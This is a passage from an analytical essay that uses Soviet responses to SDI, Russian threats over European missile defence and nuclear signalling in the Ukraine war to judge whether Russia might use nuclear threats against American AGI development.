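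Another programme would have attacked the American satellites directly. The Soviets estimated that it would cost about 5 per cent as much as the ground-based defences approved in 1985 and less than 1 per cent as much as the space weapons. The second figure exaggerates the saving, because the industry had included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite in the space-weapons programme, even the Mir space station. But the countermeasures were still much cheaper than imitating SDI.

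Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms cuts. In 1987 they effectively dropped their objections to SDI and signed a treaty with the United States that banned intermediate-range missiles. By then they were treating their own space weapons as an obstacle. Before the first launch of Skif, a spacecraft meant to carry a laser, officials removed every experiment that looked like a weapons test, and the Politburo approved the flight only at the last moment. A software error kept Skif from reaching orbit, and work on the project had stopped by September.

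Podvig reports no Soviet threat to attack the United States over SDI. The main reason is probably that countermeasures were cheap, but Moscow had other reasons for restraint. Soviet scientists thought working weapons were more than fifteen years away, and much of SDI was still laboratory research, with no deployed system to attack. Soviet leaders also wanted arms cuts for their own sake, because they worried about the nuclear confrontation and the cost of the military.

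Histories of SDI have relied almost entirely on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The strategic offense initiative*, so Kataev's papers are valuable. But they come from the defence-industry side of the government and may leave out what generals said to one another about war plans.

Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes the programme helped to end the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig thinks SDI mostly got in the way of disarmament. If Yonas is right, the country with the better technology pressured the one that was behind, whereas people expect Russia to pressure a country that is ahead of it in AGI.

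### The warnings to Poland and the Czech Republic

The George W. Bush administration formally proposed a missile defence system for Europe in 2006, with ten interceptors in Poland and a large radar in the Czech Republic. Washington said the system was meant to stop missiles from Iran, but Moscow was convinced it was aimed at Russia's missiles. The Wilson Center's *Missile Defenses in Eastern Europe* describes the Russian threats that followed as regular and predictable, so the table below gives only the main ones, including those over the later NATO system.

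| Date | Speaker | Who or what he threatened | Condition | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | General Nikolai Solovtsov, head of the missile forces | Planned sites in Poland and the Czech Republic | The two governments agree to host them | Implied |
| December 2007 | Solovtsov | The same sites | Moscow decides that the shield undermines its deterrent | Implied (intercontinental missiles) |
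| August 2008 | General Anatoly Nogovitsyn, deputy chief of the General Staff | Poland | Poland hosts the interceptors | Named |
| November 2008 | President Dmitry Medvedev | The American system in Europe | Washington goes ahead with it | Not named, but the missiles can carry them |
| November 2011 | Medvedev | Any part of the system in Europe | Russia gets no legal guarantees and milder measures fail | Not named, but the missiles can carry them |
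| May 2012 | General Nikolai Makarov, chief of the General Staff | NATO missile defence sites in Eastern Europe | The plan goes ahead and "the situation worsens" | Not named |
| March 2015 | Mikhail Vanin, ambassador to Denmark | Danish warships | Denmark joins NATO's missile defence | Named |

Solovtsov's first warning, reported in Isachenkov's *Russian gen. warns on missile defense*, came ten days after Putin had talked of a new Cold War in a speech in Munich. Solovtsov said only that his forces could target the sites if someone decided they should. According to SpaceWar's *The Future Of Russian Missile Forces*, he was discussing medium-range missiles, which Russia could deploy only if it left the 1987 treaty. By December he was talking about intercontinental missiles, which Russia already had. SpaceWar's *Russian general says missiles could target US shield* (2007) reported that he did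 "not exclude" aiming some of them at the sites.

Threatening to target a site commits Russia to much less than threatening to attack it. Missile crews can change targets quickly and out of sight, so Russia could have carried out Solovtsov's threat without hurting anyone, or dropped it unnoticed.

Poland and the United States signed their agreement on the interceptors on 14 August 2008, while Russia and Georgia were in conflict over South Ossetia. Nogovitsyn went further the next day, saying that Poland was exposing itself to a strike, "100 percent". He added that Russian doctrine allowed nuclear use against a nuclear power's allies if they helped it, according to The Moscow Times' *General Warns Poland Faces a Strike*. His argument resembles the rule on joint attacks in the 2024 Fundamentals. Medvedev, however, speaking beside the German chancellor also on 15 August, called the agreement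 sad but "not dramatic".

The US defence secretary, Robert Gates, dismissed the warning as probably "fairly empty rhetoric", Dawn reported. Poland kept to the agreement, though its foreign minister offered to let Russia inspect the base. Poland had also obtained Patriot air-defence missiles and a mutual promise of help "in case of trouble". The fighting in Georgia had made Poland more afraid of Russia, and a nuclear threat made the day after the signing could only strengthen the case for American protection.

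Medvedev made his own threat on 5 November 2008, the day after Barack Obama won the US presidential election. He said Russia would put Iskanders, short-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, in Kaliningrad to "neutralise" the system if necessary. Russia would also jam the system electronically and keep three missile regiments it had planned to disband (Medvedev, 2008, *Russian President Dmitry Medvedev on new deployments to counter US missile defence*). Medvedev blamed the plan on "the current American administration" and hoped the next one would choose better relations, which made it easier for Obama to drop it.

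### The change of plan in 2009

On 17 September 2009 Obama dropped the plan and approved a system based on a smaller interceptor, the SM-3, which ships would carry at first (Arms Control Association, *Obama Shifts Gears on Missile Defense*). The Arms Control Association later reported that Russia then suspended its plan to put Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad. If Russia's threats ever changed American policy on missile defence, this is the most likely case.

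The official reasons for the change did not include Russia. The White House's *Fact Sheet on U.S. Missile Defense Policy* (2009) cited a new assessment of Iran's missiles and a preference for proven, cost-effective technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) supported this reasoning and pointed out that the old plan would not have countered Iran's fast-growing arsenal of shorter-range missiles. Gates, who had recommended the change, wrote that Russia's attitude had "played no part in my recommendation". America's Future, in *Gates*, noted that his statement did not rule out Russia's influence on the president's decision.

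Critics saw the decision as a concession to Russia. An opinion column in The Washington Times (2009) said Russia had demanded it in return for cooperation, and that Obama appeared to have given in to bullying. Obama wanted a new arms treaty and Russian help against Iran's nuclear programme. Even the Carnegie Endowment, which approved of the change, had warned that the old plan could prevent deep cuts in Russia's nuclear forces.

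The plan also faced opposition in the Czech parliament, where the government had withdrawn the radar agreements in March 2009 because it expected to lose the vote. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Dueling Quote(s) of the Day* (2011), Gates told a Senate hearing in 2011 that the European site "was not going to happen" because the Czechs would not approve the radar. Russia may have contributed to that opposition by quieter means. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) describes Russian efforts to make Czechs distrust their government's decisions, along with reports that Russian intelligence officers cultivated local politicians.

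Relations with Russia very probably influenced Obama's decision, because he was negotiating New START at the time. There is much less evidence that he feared a missile attack on Poland. Moscow may therefore have got part of what it wanted because it could offer cooperation on arms control and Iran. It could also offer cooperation in a dispute over AGI.

### From legal guarantees to pre-emption

Moscow's success did not last, because the new plan also included land-based interceptors in Romania and Poland. In November 2011 Medvedev said that he had welcomed the 2009 decision but that the new system could weaken Russia's deterrent within six to eight years. NATO had turned down his proposal for a joint system in which Russia would be responsible for one sector. He now wanted a legal guarantee with "specific military-technical criteria", so that Russia could check whether the system threatened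 it. His full statement is in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Statement on the situation with NATO countries missile defense system in Europe*.

The countermeasures that Medvedev announced became steadily more threatening. Russia would activate a radar in Kaliningrad, protect its nuclear forces better, equip new missiles to penetrate defences and prepare to disable the system's guidance. It would deploy missiles able to destroy the sites only if these steps proved insufficient. It might also leave New START. In *Medvedev's Statement on Missile Defense Might Postpone Russia Dialogue Until 2013*, Sokov (2011) thought the statement sounded more threatening than it was and read it as a sign that Moscow was giving up on serious talks until after the next American presidential election.

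Makarov went further at a conference in Moscow on 3 May 2012, a few weeks before a NATO summit in Chicago. He said that Russia would decide "to use destructive force pre-emptively" if the situation worsened, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia threatens NATO with preemptive strike* (2012). Such an attack would have been preventive rather than pre-emptive. At the same conference, NATO's deputy secretary general, Alexander Vershbow, answered that Russia's intercontinental missiles were too fast and sophisticated for the planned interceptors. Alongside the threat, Russian officials repeated their offer to run the shield jointly.

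In March 2015 Vanin, Russia's ambassador to Denmark, made the most explicit nuclear threat of the series. Denmark had agreed the previous August to contribute to NATO's missile shield. Vanin told the newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* that if Denmark joined, "Danish warships become targets for Russian nuclear missiles", according to DW's *Russia threatens Denmark over missile shield* (2015). He also told Danish taxpayers that the shield would be expensive and make them less safe, but added, "But it's your decision", in the translation published in SLDinfo's *The Russian Ambassador to Denmark Threatens the Danes* (2015).

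Denmark's foreign minister, Martin Lidegaard, said that Vanin had "crossed the line" (The Moscow Times, *Danish Minister Calls Out Russia on Nuclear Weapons Threat*, 2015). A NATO spokesperson promised to defend every ally and said the remarks would "erode confidence in Russia" (The Copenhagen Post, *NATO condemns Russian nuclear threat against Denmark*, 2015).

The United States cancelled the most advanced interceptors in the European plan in March 2013, citing budget cuts and a growing threat from North Korea. These interceptors worried Russia most, so the timing raises the same question as in 2009. The United States still built both land sites. The Romanian one, at Deveselu, began operating in 2016, and the Polish one, at Redzikowo, formally opened in November 2024. Russia carried out its threat to base Iskanders in Kaliningrad and developed new delivery systems to get past missile defences,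 but it did not strike either site.

The threats failed against the governments that Russia threatened publicly, but they may have had some effect on others. A government that privately decided not to host a radar because it feared becoming a target would have had good reason to give a different explanation.

### How AGI differs as a target

Moscow named targets in Poland, the Czech Republic and Denmark, which have no nuclear weapons, but not in the United States when it was developing missile defence at home. The difference could be a coincidence, since different leaders were in charge and SDI had no finished sites. It would also be expected of a government that prefers to threaten countries that cannot destroy it. A Russian threat to stop AGI would have to target mainly the United States, the country Moscow has been most careful with.

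Russia might find it easier to threaten an American ally that hosts a US data centre, especially one that runs military AI. A Russian ambassador could use Vanin's argument almost unchanged, telling voters that they were paying to become a target. But the result would matter less, because a company can train a model almost anywhere with enough electricity, whereas the Czech radar had to be in Europe to track missiles from Iran.

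The planned Polish base would have put ten interceptors at one military site, where a successful attack would have destroyed them all. The largest AI data centres are about as easy to find as a missile base, and destroying one could interrupt a training run. But a company can keep copies of a model elsewhere and move the work to other data centres, and its researchers would still know how to build the next model. Russia would probably have to attack many sites to cause a long delay. Most of these are civilian buildings that also serve ordinary customers, so a threat against them would be harder to justify to countries such as India and Brazil.

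Missile defence also gave Moscow convenient dates for its warnings. Nogovitsyn spoke the day after a signing ceremony, and Makarov shortly before a summit. AGI may have no such date. Developers could disagree for months about whether a system qualified, and outsiders might learn of it late. An early threat would demand that Washington give up something that might never exist, but by the time Russia had proof, the United States might already have the advantage that Russia feared. The opening of a huge data centre or the handover of a model to the Pentagon would be a clearer occasion for a threat, though neither would mean that AGI had been completed.

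A settlement over AGI would also be harder to write than one over missile defence. In 2011 Medvedev could ask for technical criteria because engineers can describe an interceptor by its speed, range and location. Poland had also been willing to admit Russian inspectors. Governments could perhaps limit the computing power used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of chips. Vershbow could say that NATO's interceptors were too slow to catch a Russian missile, but no American official could give a similarly simple assurance about what an AGI would be unable to do.

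These differences all make a nuclear threat over AGI less likely to work than the threats over missile defence. Russia could still be more likely to try one, because it has fewer countermeasures to AGI than the Soviet Union had to missile defence. Soviet engineers could answer a space laser with decoys and spinning missiles. Russia could similarly answer some military uses of AI with more mobile launchers, better camouflage and backup command posts, but it has no cheap countermeasure if AGI makes the American economy and armed forces better at almost everything. The Soviet Union also had the resources in 1985 to imitate parts of SDI, while Russia has too few chips to do the same with AGI.

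Two cases involving the same rivals and the same kind of technology are not enough to predict what Russia would do about AGI. They do rule out the simplest prediction, that a nuclear power will issue an ultimatum or attack whenever it falls behind in a technology that threatens its deterrent. They also show that Russian officials are willing to make nuclear threats over a technology that has not harmed anyone, so a similar threat over AI is not far-fetched.

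Moscow did not have to decide in either case how to respond to a missile defence that was about to work. Velikhov's commission estimated that the Soviet Union had until about 2000, and in 2011 Medvedev thought Russia had six to eight years. If Putin's advisers told him that an American AI system would within months be able to find every Russian submarine and mobile launcher, he could not safely wait as Gorbachev did.

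## Nuclear signals from the invasion of Ukraine to late 2026

The war in Ukraine offers far more evidence of how Russia uses its nuclear arsenal as leverage than the disputes over missile defence do. Russia's threats over missile defence came months or years apart, but its officials have invoked nuclear weapons hundreds of times since the invasion in February 2022. They mostly wanted to keep NATO out of the fighting and limit Western help for Ukraine. NATO did stay out, but its members supplied most of the kinds of weapon Russia had warned them about and eventually let Ukraine fire some of them into Russia.

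### The start of the invasion

On 3 January 2022 Russia joined the United States, China, France and Britain in affirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. According to PRIO's *Spectre of Escalation Over the Ukraine War*, it had just held a large exercise of its strategic nuclear forces, and had moved the exercise from its usual date in October to make its warnings more convincing.

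In his speech on 24 February, the morning of the invasion, Putin told anyone thinking of interfering that Russia's response would lead to "consequences that you have never faced in your history". Three days later he ordered the military to put its deterrent forces on a "special regime of combat duty". Western specialists did not recognise the phrase as a standard alert level, and the order seems to have done little more than add staff at command posts. The Pentagon saw no significant change in Russia's nuclear forces. It did not change its own alert level, and it postponed a routine missile test so that Moscow would not misread it.

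Putin demanded that other countries stay out of the war. The German research institute SWP, which has kept a chronology of nuclear signals since the invasion, concluded that he was using nuclear threats to create a sanctuary for his army. In October, SWP (2022) wrote that "the West neither crossed, nor questioned" this limit on foreign intervention.

### The alarm over Kherson

By September 2022 Russia was losing ground quickly. On 21 September Putin called up reservists and said that Russia would use every means it had if its territorial integrity came under threat, adding, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, a newsletter article, notes that this extended his threat to land his army was already losing. Around Kherson, about 30,000 Russian soldiers had a wide river behind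 them, and its crossings were under Ukrainian fire. When Russia lost the town of Lyman on 1 October, the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov publicly called for the use of a low-yield nuclear weapon.

*Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023) recounts that President Biden told donors on 6 October 2022 that the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis. Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that American intelligence agencies had put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops at Kherson. Woodward had this estimate second-hand, and it applied only if the troops were surrounded, so it does not mean that the agencies thought nuclear war was as likely as not that autumn.

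American officials said at the time that they had seen no sign of Russia moving warheads. But Perkovich (2026) writes that public and secret evidence from late September to early October indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of a non-strategic nuclear weapon. Both accounts could be true, since generals could have discussed a plan without doing anything visible to satellites.

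Washington warned Moscow in public and in private of catastrophic consequences and kept sending weapons. In November Russia pulled its troops back across the river, apparently with most of them intact. Putin thereby let Ukraine retake a regional capital that he had annexed only six weeks earlier and had threatened to defend by all means. It is unclear whether the American warnings restrained him, the successful retreat removed his reason to escalate, or he never intended to use a nuclear weapon.

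### Weapons for Belarus

On 25 March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station non-strategic nuclear weapons in Belarus. He cited Britain's plan to send Ukraine depleted-uranium ammunition as the immediate reason. Britain sent the ammunition anyway, and the United States saw no need to change its nuclear posture.

This signal involved more construction than any other. Russia adapted ten Belarusian Su-25 aircraft to carry nuclear weapons and transferred Iskander launchers to Belarus. Kristensen and colleagues report that workers have since built a four-layered security perimeter and air defence positions at a Cold War depot near Asipovichy, in the centre of the country, and that a railway line there was nearly complete in March 2026. Officials have also installed radiation indicators on nearby buildings.

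The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in December 2023 that Russia had finished delivering the weapons, and a year later that his country had "dozens" of warheads. Kristensen and colleagues found no conclusive public evidence that any had arrived by March 2026. Russia may therefore have gained most of the political effect of a deployment without moving any warheads there.

### Exercises, a new doctrine and the Oreshnik

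In the spring of 2024 Western governments were arguing over whether to send soldiers to Ukraine and whether Ukraine could fire Western missiles into Russia. On 6 May Russia announced exercises with non-strategic nuclear weapons, which it called a response to provocative statements by Western officials. Later that month crews practised collecting training warheads, fitting them to missiles and driving to launch positions, the same steps foreign intelligence services would look for before a real attack. By the end of May, Biden had let Ukraine fire American weapons at military targets just across the border from Kharkiv.

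Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August and held part of it for more than six months. Russia fought back with conventional weapons. On 12 September Putin warned that if Western countries let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles deep into Russia, they would be at war with Russia, and two weeks later he previewed the changes to the Fundamentals. Biden did not allow such strikes until mid-November. On 19 November Ukraine hit an arms depot in the Bryansk region with American ATACMS missiles, and Putin signed the new text the same day.

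Two days later Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Russia had never used the Oreshnik in combat before. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, and Russia notified the United States about half an hour before the launch. Moscow wanted to frighten Western governments but took care that nobody would mistake the strike for a nuclear attack. Ukraine kept firing Western missiles into Russia afterward.

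### New weapons and talk of nuclear tests

In late October 2025 Russia tested the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo about a week apart. It also held its annual strategic exercise, in which a submarine launched a missile from the Barents Sea and Tu-95 bombers fired cruise missiles. Putin did not attach a specific demand to the tests or the exercise. The United States had just imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies, and Trump had been considering whether to send Ukraine long-range Tomahawk missiles, so Putin probably wanted to remind Washington of Russia's nuclear capabilities.

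Trump responded by announcing, minutes before he landed in South Korea to meet Xi, that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, according to The Nightly's *Trump and Xi ease off the trade war*. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions, which the United States had not carried out for more than thirty years, or missile flights, which are routine. Belousov, the Russian defence minister, took him to mean explosions and recommended immediate preparations for full-scale nuclear tests. Putin told officials to draw up proposals on whether to begin preparing, though people sometimes describe this as an order to test.

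Russia could probably carry out a nuclear test fairly quickly. It withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty in 2023, and the head of its Arctic test site said in September 2024 that the site was fully ready. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Transitions to Nuclear Intimidation* cites the retired colonel Mikhail Khodarenok, who said a modern test needed only a shaft and a device with a yield in the kilotons. Experts have suggested Russia could use a test explosion as the first step up its nuclear escalation ladder. That would be a much stronger signal than a speech, and Russia could send it without attacking anyone. It would also free the United States to test, and Russia previously said it would not test first.

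### The Kaliningrad warnings

On 29 September 2026 the Russian embassy in Ireland claimed that NATO was preparing an air and naval blockade of Kaliningrad. It said Russia would be ready to use "all its arsenal, including nuclear weapons" if NATO countries tried to isolate the region, according to ABC News' *Russia warns NATO of a possible nuclear response* (2026). Several other Russian embassies issued similar statements. Gândul's *Rusia avertizează NATO cu atacuri nucleare dacă izolează Kaliningradul* reported that Russia also sent NATO a diplomatic note warning that it might strike "decision-making centres" in member states from the start of a conflict.

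Peskov told reporters that the diplomats were only reminding European "hotheads" of Russia's policy documents, but their threat went further than those documents. The Fundamentals treat the isolation of Russian territory as a danger but not as grounds for nuclear use. Russia had made an explicit nuclear threat over a listed danger without changing its doctrine, and it could do the same over AI.

Putin was more careful at Valdai on 1 October. Kommersant reported that he approved of the note but said the question of using all of Russia's weapons would "inevitably and immediately" come up if Kaliningrad or another region were directly attacked. He called this an answer to Western intimidation. According to a Moscow Times article reprinted by the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az, he also said Russia would have to consider such weapons because it would be facing an opponent twice its size, with great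 economic and military potential, and would use its own "competitive advantages".

Putin's explanation is probably the best support in the record for nuclear leverage over AGI. He argued that Russia's nuclear weapons make up for its weakness in people and money, and he could make the same argument about its weakness in chips. But he was talking about an attack on Russia, and he discussed AI in the same session without connecting it to the nuclear warning.

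NATO denied that it was targeting Kaliningrad and condemned the "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric". According to the Greek site Newsbeast, a senior European defence official called the note serious because Russia had not threatened Europe in this way since the Cold War, while a NATO diplomat considered it one more attempt at intimidation. Russia does not appear to have moved any nuclear weapons alongside the warnings, though it already had Iskander missiles in the region.

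No blockade followed, but that is hardly a success for Russia, since there is no good evidence that NATO had planned one. Outlook India's *Putin's NATO Warning* describes a more ordinary dispute from June 2022, when Lithuania stopped goods under EU sanctions from crossing its territory to Kaliningrad. Moscow called that a blockade too. The EU settled the dispute within weeks by letting most of the goods through by rail.

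### The Shenzhen declaration

Seven weeks after the Kaliningrad note, on 19 November 2026, Putin, Trump and Xi reaffirmed in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, explains that Ronald Reagan used the phrase in 1984 and that he and Gorbachev adopted it at their Geneva summit the following year. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

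The declaration is a poor guide to whether Russia will make nuclear threats, because a government can sincerely want to avoid nuclear war and still use other countries' fear of one. Russia had endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, and Putin threatened other countries with unprecedented consequences before the end of February. Medvedev published his argument for a pre-emptive nuclear strike four days after Shenzhen.

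Putin went ahead with the summit and signed the declaration after another Ukrainian attack on a valuable target. WGCU's *Trump, Xi and Putin meet as global alliances hang in the balance* (2026) reported that hours before the leaders met, Ukraine hit the bridge between Russia and Crimea for the third time that week and put it out of use for months. Moscow considers Crimea part of Russia, and the bridge is Putin's best-known building project.

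The Shenzhen summit is also a small test of whether nuclear weapons can win Russia a place in negotiations over AI. Russia took part, and Trump wanted to discuss nuclear arms there, but the joint text does not mention AI, as the Greek site Newsbomb noted. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing, but he did not include Putin in that agreement.

### How researchers count the signals

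The most detailed record is an expanded version of the SWP chronology that Anna Clara Arndt and Liviu Horovitz began in 2022. SWP now produces it with the Peace Research Center Prague. Horovitz and Smetana, in *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, describe a dataset of more than 400 statements and actions by Russia and the West between autumn 2021 and January 2025. They sort Russian signals into eight types:

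- restating existing doctrine
- threatening nuclear use under new or more specific conditions
- acting, for example by testing a missile or holding an exercise
- hinting at a future change of policy
- formally changing policy
- warning that events could get out of control
- blaming the West for Russia's own steps
- trying to lower the tension

By these definitions, the Kaliningrad note was a threat with a new condition, the Burevestnik test was an action, and Belousov's talk of nuclear tests was a hint. The Shenzhen declaration would count as an attempt to lower tension. A Russian demand that an American company stop training a model or face a nuclear strike would belong in the second group.

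Most Russian signals were warnings that the war could get out of control, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025). An official who says that Western missiles could lead to disaster does not commit Russia to act, so Russia loses little credibility if nothing happens. Western officials mostly tried to deter Russian nuclear use and calm the situation, and rarely made nuclear threats themselves.

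The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied the first 18 months of the war. According to CFISS, which reposted the resulting brief, the study's database contains nearly 450 public statements. CSIS's *The Long Shadow* reports as its main finding that Russian leaders stepped up their nuclear signalling when they suffered battlefield setbacks. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, similarly describes the threats as rising and falling rather than steadily escalating.

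The CSIS pattern fits 2022 very well but 2024 less well. Russia was gaining ground in Ukraine for most of 2024, and its strongest signals that year came when Western governments were deciding how Ukraine could use their missiles. Foreign decisions can prompt Russian nuclear threats even when Russia is doing well in the war. This matters for AGI because a breakthrough at an American company would also be a foreign event rather than a battlefield defeat.

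Both datasets cover only public material, and researchers had to use their judgment to select and classify the statements. Totals also depend heavily on what each team counts as a threat. Schneider, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says CSIS documented more than 200 threats of nuclear use in 2022–23, which is less than half of the statements in its database. The data cannot rule out a Russian threat over AI, because both teams were studying the war in Ukraine rather than looking for such a threat, and the longer dataset stops in January 2025.

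### What the threats achieved

Horovitz and Arndt (2022), in *Russia's catch-all nuclear rhetoric in its war against Ukraine*, assessed Russia's nuclear threats separately for each of its aims. They thought Russia had deterred foreign intervention, had been rather unsuccessful in discouraging aid and sanctions, and was trying to coerce Kyiv bit by bit. Their assessment still holds up well four years later.

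| What Russia wanted | Type of threat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NATO forces stay out of the war | Deterrence | They stayed out |
| No advanced Western weapons for Ukraine | Deterrence, then compellence once deliveries began | Tanks and long-range missiles arrived in 2023, F-16 fighters in 2024 |
| No Western missiles fired into Russia | Deterrence | Biden allowed strikes near the border in May 2024 and deeper ones that November |
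| Ukraine gives up the annexed regions | Compellence | Ukraine retook Kherson city and went on fighting |
| NATO does not isolate Kaliningrad | Deterrence | No blockade, but no sign that NATO had planned one |

Even the West's decision not to intervene is hard to credit entirely to Russia's threats. Biden had said before the invasion that he would not send American troops to fight in Ukraine. He wanted to avoid a war with Russia because it has nuclear weapons, which he would have known without Putin mentioning them. The threats may have made a difference later, when Macron and others raised the possibility of sending soldiers.

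Russia's signals also had effects it presumably did not want. Kristensen and colleagues think concern about Russia's modernisation and nuclear threats has contributed to higher defence spending and to decisions by France, Britain and the United States to enlarge their arsenals.

### Did the threats work by causing delay?

The case that the threats worked depends on the timing of Western aid. In March 2022 Biden's government rejected a Polish offer to help transfer Soviet-designed fighters to Ukraine, and Schneider quotes Biden as saying that this would mean "World War III". Poland and Slovakia sent such aircraft a year later. Biden refused to provide F-16s in January 2023 and agreed that spring to let allies provide them, but the first ones didn't arrive until the summer of 2024. Delays like these gave Russia time to dig trenches, lay minefields and move aircraft out of range. Olaf Scholz,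 then the German chancellor, never sent Taurus cruise missiles.

Fear of nuclear war was only one reason for the delays. Ukrainian pilots needed months of training, Western armies had small stocks of some missiles, and a dispute in the US Congress held up a large aid package from late 2023 until April 2024. Nobody can reliably work out how much of the delay Russian threats caused.

Sceptics think Russia weakened its threats by repeating them. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) accepts that the threats constrained Biden, but argues that they have since lost much of their power to shape Western policy. It attributes this to Trump's different approach and to Russia's habit of showing off weapons that do not live up to their publicity. The Russian experts who called for limited nuclear strikes also thought the existing threats were failing. *Moscow Does Not Believe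 in Tears* (Fink, Rosa-Hernandez and Overfield, 2024) describes others in Moscow who wanted more aggressive signalling with nuclear forces.

Both arguments are probably right about different stages of the war. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes Biden's policy as "learning by doing". He wanted to help Ukraine without starting a war between NATO and Russia, but he could not reliably predict what Putin would tolerate. His government therefore tended to add one type of weapon at a time and watch the reaction. This slowed aid, but each step that drew no nuclear response made Western governments more confident about the next one.

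But Desyatnikov overstates how much force the threats have lost. European officials disagreed about whether to take the Kaliningrad note seriously, which suggests that some still take the threats seriously. Western governments also seem to have judged threats more by the circumstances than by the wording. They were most frightened in October 2022, when a large Russian force was in danger and intelligence suggested that generals were discussing nuclear use. Repeating a threat therefore does not make it less credible if the situation behind it has changed.

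### What the record suggests about AGI

Russia's threats in these years were about its territory, the war and the survival of its government. In the main episodes, it never demanded that another country stop developing a technology. Russia has been restrained even towards Western arms factories, whose products kill Russian soldiers. According to the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg, Putin said at Valdai in October 2026 that Russia tracked where Ukraine's weapons came from but would not necessarily strike the companies that made them immediately. A company training an AI model in Texas does Russia much less direct harm than those factories do.

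The threats worked best when Western governments already wanted to do what Russia asked. Few voters in NATO countries wanted to fight Russia, so their leaders gave up little by staying out. The American government and American companies very much want AGI, and they would worry that China would keep developing it if they stopped. In that respect, a threat over AGI would be more like the threats over arms deliveries, which governments had strong reasons to resist.

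A threat over AGI might also cause some delay. Russia would still not catch up, but the delay might help it by giving governments time to negotiate limits on military AI, or by giving Russia time to make its missiles harder to find.

Russia has also refrained from using nuclear weapons after attacks that came close to meeting its doctrine's conditions for their use. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, part of the system for detecting an American missile attack. In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers on the ground. Moscow could have argued that either attack met the doctrine's condition on interference with its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it responded with conventional weapons. Since it did not use nuclear weapons after actual damage to its nuclear forces, it seems unlikely to use them over a training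 run that has caused no damage.

The nuclear threats were more useful to Russia as cover for a conventional war. According to an April 2022 SWP study, Putin was using nuclear weapons to shield his war of aggression from outside interference, which went beyond what his published doctrine allowed (SWP). He could try the same after attacking an American AI data centre. But in 2022 he was trying to keep the United States out of a war in another country, and American leaders would find it much harder to hold back after an attack on their own territory.

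Russia lost some bombers, a regional capital and, for a while, part of the Kursk region, but none of these losses threatened to bring down its government or leave it unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. An AGI that could find every Russian submarine and mobile launcher might do both, which is a serious objection to drawing reassurance from this record. Horovitz and Arndt, who thought nuclear use in Ukraine unlikely, made an exception for events that severely endangered the regime's survival. The most dangerous weeks of the war also came when Russia was losing fastest.

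The objection is sound for an AI system that could disarm Russia or overthrow its government, but not equally for everything that Russian leaders might call existential. In his speech on 24 February 2022, Putin described the confrontation over Ukraine as a matter of life and death for Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* similarly suggests that Moscow may have used nuclear references to convey that Putin saw Ukraine's fate as close to existential for Russia. Yet Putin then accepted repeated defeats in Ukraine without using a nuclear weapon.

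American officials would therefore have good reason to doubt Putin if he called AGI a threat to Russia's existence, because he said much the same about Ukraine and then did not use nuclear weapons. They might doubt him even if he meant it. To convince them, he would probably have to do something with his nuclear forces that he did not do in 2022, such as moving warheads out of storage. That would make an accident or a mistaken response more likely.

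## What statistical studies say about nuclear threats

The war in Ukraine shows how Russia behaves, but one war cannot settle whether nuclear weapons usually help a state get its way. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing how often states with nuclear weapons won across many decades of demands and crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) notes that some of these studies found no effect, some a limited one and some a substantial one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team counted, and very few of the cases involved an actual nuclear threat.

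### Demands by nuclear states

For a long time researchers had no good data on compellence. As Todd Sechser explained in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, the two standard datasets of disputes and crises do not separate compellent threats from deterrent ones. He therefore built a dataset of compellent threats alone. It contains 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded, in speech or in writing, that another state do something, and backed the demand with a threat of military force. States with nuclear weapons made 50 of these threats.

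*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) used these data and concluded that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the pair's later book on the subject, gives a success rate of 20 per cent for nuclear states and 32 per cent for other states. Nuclear states did no better against targets without nuclear weapons, succeeding only 16 per cent of the time. These figures don't show that nuclear weapons make a state worse at coercion, because nuclear states made only fifty threats, and six more successes would have brought them level with the others.

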